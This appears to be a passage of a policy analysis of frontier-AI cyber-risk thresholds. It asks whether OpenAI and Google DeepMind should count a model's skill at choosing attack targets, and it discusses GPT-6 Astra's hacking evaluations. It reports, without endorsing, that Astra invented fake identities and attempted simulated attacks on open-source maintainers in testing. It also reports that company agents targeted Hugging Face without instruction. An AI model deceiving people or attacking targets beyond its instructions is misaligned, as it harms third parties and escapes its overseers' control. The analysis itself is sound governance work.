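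For the EU code, OpenAI describes the risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks that AI makes possible by lowering barriers for attackers or increasing the impact of their operations. Better target selection could increase that impact, but OpenAI's examples are finding flaws, writing exploits, using them in operations and scaling up attacks.

US government testing is harder to assess. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra, but it named neither the agencies nor their criteria.

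| Definition | Closest wording to strategic judgment | What it leaves out or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks | whether assessing victims counts as a bottleneck |
| OpenAI, Critical | devising and executing new strategies from a general goal | good judgment without strong hacking skills |
| OpenAI, top tier for regulators | running a campaign without direction | whether that includes choosing the victims |
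| Google DeepMind, scope of cyber risk | helping to prepare an attack | which parts of preparation matter |

### What the evidence for GPT-6 Astra tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports test results and safeguards for the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for hacking. It repeats both conditions, but nearly all of its evidence concerns the exploit condition.

The automated tests measure technical skills such as turning known flaws into exploits and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the reverse-engineering tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's internal systems, while Sol broke through one.

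OpenAI's experts also told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra took 29 hours to get through the defenses of a browser version that lacked some security features, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It found a way to gain extra privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

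These tests required some judgment, because Astra had to decide which parts of the software to study and when to drop an idea. But the experts chose the targets and the goals, so Astra never had to assess whether a target was worth attacking.

Irregular's multi-stage scenarios are the best evidence on the strategy condition, but success in them depends on technical skill as well as planning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the Critical rating with exploit results and makes no separate finding about strategy. This is consistent with the framework, which requires only one condition to be met.

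In its system card, OpenAI says it assesses the risk of misuse "at the operation and campaign level." It considers three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, it asks whether Astra makes it easier to find flaws, write exploits, link the steps together and keep an intrusion going. It doesn't list choosing a victim, perhaps because each scenario already implies the kind of victim.

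According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the system card also describes outside tests of Astra's behavior in which it invented fake identities and tried to attack the people who maintain open-source software. The attacks were simulated. Targeting maintainers to reach the users of their software is a strategic choice, much like the SolarWinds hackers' choice of a supplier, but the attempt doesn't show that Astra picked the best route.

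### The case for including it

A definition limited to exploits would exclude a model that makes ordinary tools more harmful. The hypothetical ransomware group can already get into 40 companies, so a model could help it do more damage just by identifying the company a shutdown would hurt most, even if the model scored low on hacking tests.

It is unclear how often this would happen. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* found that models in late 2025 were good at individual technical steps but weak at strategy, meaning keeping track of a network and changing course when a route was blocked. Nobody seems to have documented a model that is good at strategy but weak at the technical steps. The most likely candidates are cheap models that know a lot about business but are mediocre at hacking, especially if criminals can buy access to networks from brokers.

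The case for including strategic judgment is stronger for the safeguards on a model that has already crossed a technical threshold. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says these safeguards must stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or carrying out whole attacks on well-protected targets. A user who asks which of 40 companies would lose the most from a week's shutdown is doing neither. If the safeguards worked perfectly against hacking, advice on whom to attack could be the main help a criminal still got from the model. This is an inference from OpenAI's wording, and the company may monitor such requests anyway.

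Advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also gives some support to including strategic judgment. The Forum advises companies to work out which stages of an attack AI could help with and to look for bottlenecks where that help would matter most. It doesn't specifically call for tests of strategic judgment, but a company that applied this advice to ransomware gangs would have to consider how they assess their victims.

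The Hugging Face incident is another reason to look at target selection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company's agents were "not instructed to target Hugging Face." OpenAI hadn't rated any model Critical at that point. Hacking scores couldn't have shown that a model would target a company without being told to. A test of how well a model picks profitable victims might not have shown it either, because the incident depended on the models' inclinations as well as their abilities.

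In OpenAI's framework, hacking is the only category whose High threshold requires safeguards against a model's own unauthorized actions. The wording of that threshold therefore affects protection against incidents like this one as well as against criminals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry "about the thresholds, especially for cyber."

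### The case against

The most practical objection to including strategic judgment is that nobody can yet measure it well enough to enforce a limit on it. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if tests can measure it in a way that reflects the potential for severe harm, and it has no such test for choosing victims. Irregular, which builds some of the best tests of planning within an attack, also calls this kind of ability difficult to evaluate.

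If dangerous models were rare, most of a poor test's alarms would be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 models have dangerous strategic judgment, and that a test classifies each model correctly 80% of the time. It would flag eight of the dangerous models and miss two, but it would also flag 18 of the other 90. About 70% of its alarms would therefore be false.

False alarms can be disruptive. After the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company would be reluctant to take such steps over a disagreement among experts about whether a fictional law firm or a fictional parts maker was the better target.

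Vague criteria also give companies more room to decide in their own favor. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind (2025) says the company has been trying to make its critical levels more precise.

But the technical wording is vague too. OpenAI's exploit condition requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems," but doesn't say how many or how well protected they must be. OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold, while Irregular found that Astra's abilities didn't extend to attacks on "fully hardened targets." The two may mean different things by "hardened." Vagueness is therefore a weak reason to leave out strategic judgment while keeping the technical conditions as they are, though it is a reason to write clear criteria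 for strategic judgment.

Planning also has many legitimate uses. A model that can tell which supplier a hospital depends on most could help the hospital decide which systems to protect first, an insurer set prices, or a bank plan for a crisis. Exploits for unknown flaws are useful to defenders too, but an AI company can restrict exploit writing to approved security professionals without affecting most of its customers. It can't do the same with questions about which companies are vulnerable to a shutdown. This is a good argument against blocking planning in general, but not against measuring it.

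Another objection is that adding strategic judgment to the definition might not change any decisions. OpenAI tightened its controls on August 7, when it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. Once the exploit results had settled that question, no strategy score could have changed the rating. The rating of the strongest models therefore probably doesn't depend on strategic judgment, although the choice of which requests to monitor might.

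The frameworks also cover much larger harms than most criminals cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document for regulators has lower thresholds, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the risk model described earlier, a ransomware attack on a small company causes about $800,000 in harm. It would take more than 1,200 such attacks to reach $1 billion, and they would probably count as separate incidents.

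By these definitions, a model could therefore be dangerous if it helped a saboteur find the one supplier whose failure would shut down hundreds of hospitals, but not if it only helped a gang choose slightly richer victims. If the definitions include strategic judgment, they should focus on decisions like the saboteur's. That would also make the wording less vague and exclude most ordinary business advice.

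### Report it without setting a limit

Developers could measure strategic judgment and publish the result without tying it to a pause. OpenAI's framework already has a suitable place for this in its "Research Categories", which include abilities that could contribute to severe harm but need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. One of them is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI promises to work on better measurements for these categories and to publish summaries where feasible.

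Google introduced a different intermediate option in April 2026. Its "Tracked Capability Levels" cover significant risks below its critical levels and call for proportionate safeguards. None of them covers hacking so far, but Google says it may add levels for more kinds of risk.

Neither company has proposed using these options for target selection. Long-range autonomy comes close to covering it, but a model could carry out a long attack by itself after a person had chosen the victim. A separate measure could show how much better the model's choices of target were than those made by a simple rule. Because the result wouldn't trigger a pause, an error would do less damage. But a company could also publish a worrying result and do nothing about it.

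### Say what the tests left out

The easiest change to make now would be to require developers to disclose which decisions they didn't test. In a system card, they could state who chose the targets in each test, whether the model had to judge the targets' value, and whether waiting or giving up could ever be the right answer. In OpenAI's tests of Astra on the browser and the operating system, for instance, the experts chose the targets. Developers could also state which of the two Critical conditions the evidence supports.

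Developers already write this kind of caveat about other tests. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to say that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings." The *Frontier Governance Framework* also treats one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A similar statement about target selection would take almost no effort to write and would reveal little to attackers.

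A regulator could enforce this disclosure requirement without judging anyone's strategy, because it would only need to check the answers against the test records. Companies might respond with the same standard paragraph in every system card, but asking about each test separately would make that harder. Disclosure would prevent readers from mistaking a good result on exploits for evidence about the whole attack, though it wouldn't measure the risk.

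### Act on observed misuse

A rule could instead take effect when a developer finds that attackers rely on its model's strategic advice. Companies already respond to incidents as well as test results. OpenAI is revising its framework partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Google considers the frequency and severity of related past events when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

A workable trigger would need a clear definition, such as several confirmed cases in which a model proposed a victim and the attacker then targeted it. The OALABS attacker, for example, asked Claude for a ranking only after breaking in, and nobody knows whether the ranking was any good. A trigger that requires a proper test of the model's judgment would therefore make more sense than one that requires an immediate pause.

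Misuse records also become available only after attackers have used the advice. The trigger would work especially badly for open-weight models, because their developers can't see how most people use them and can't recall them once they are released. Developers would have to run the test on those models before release.
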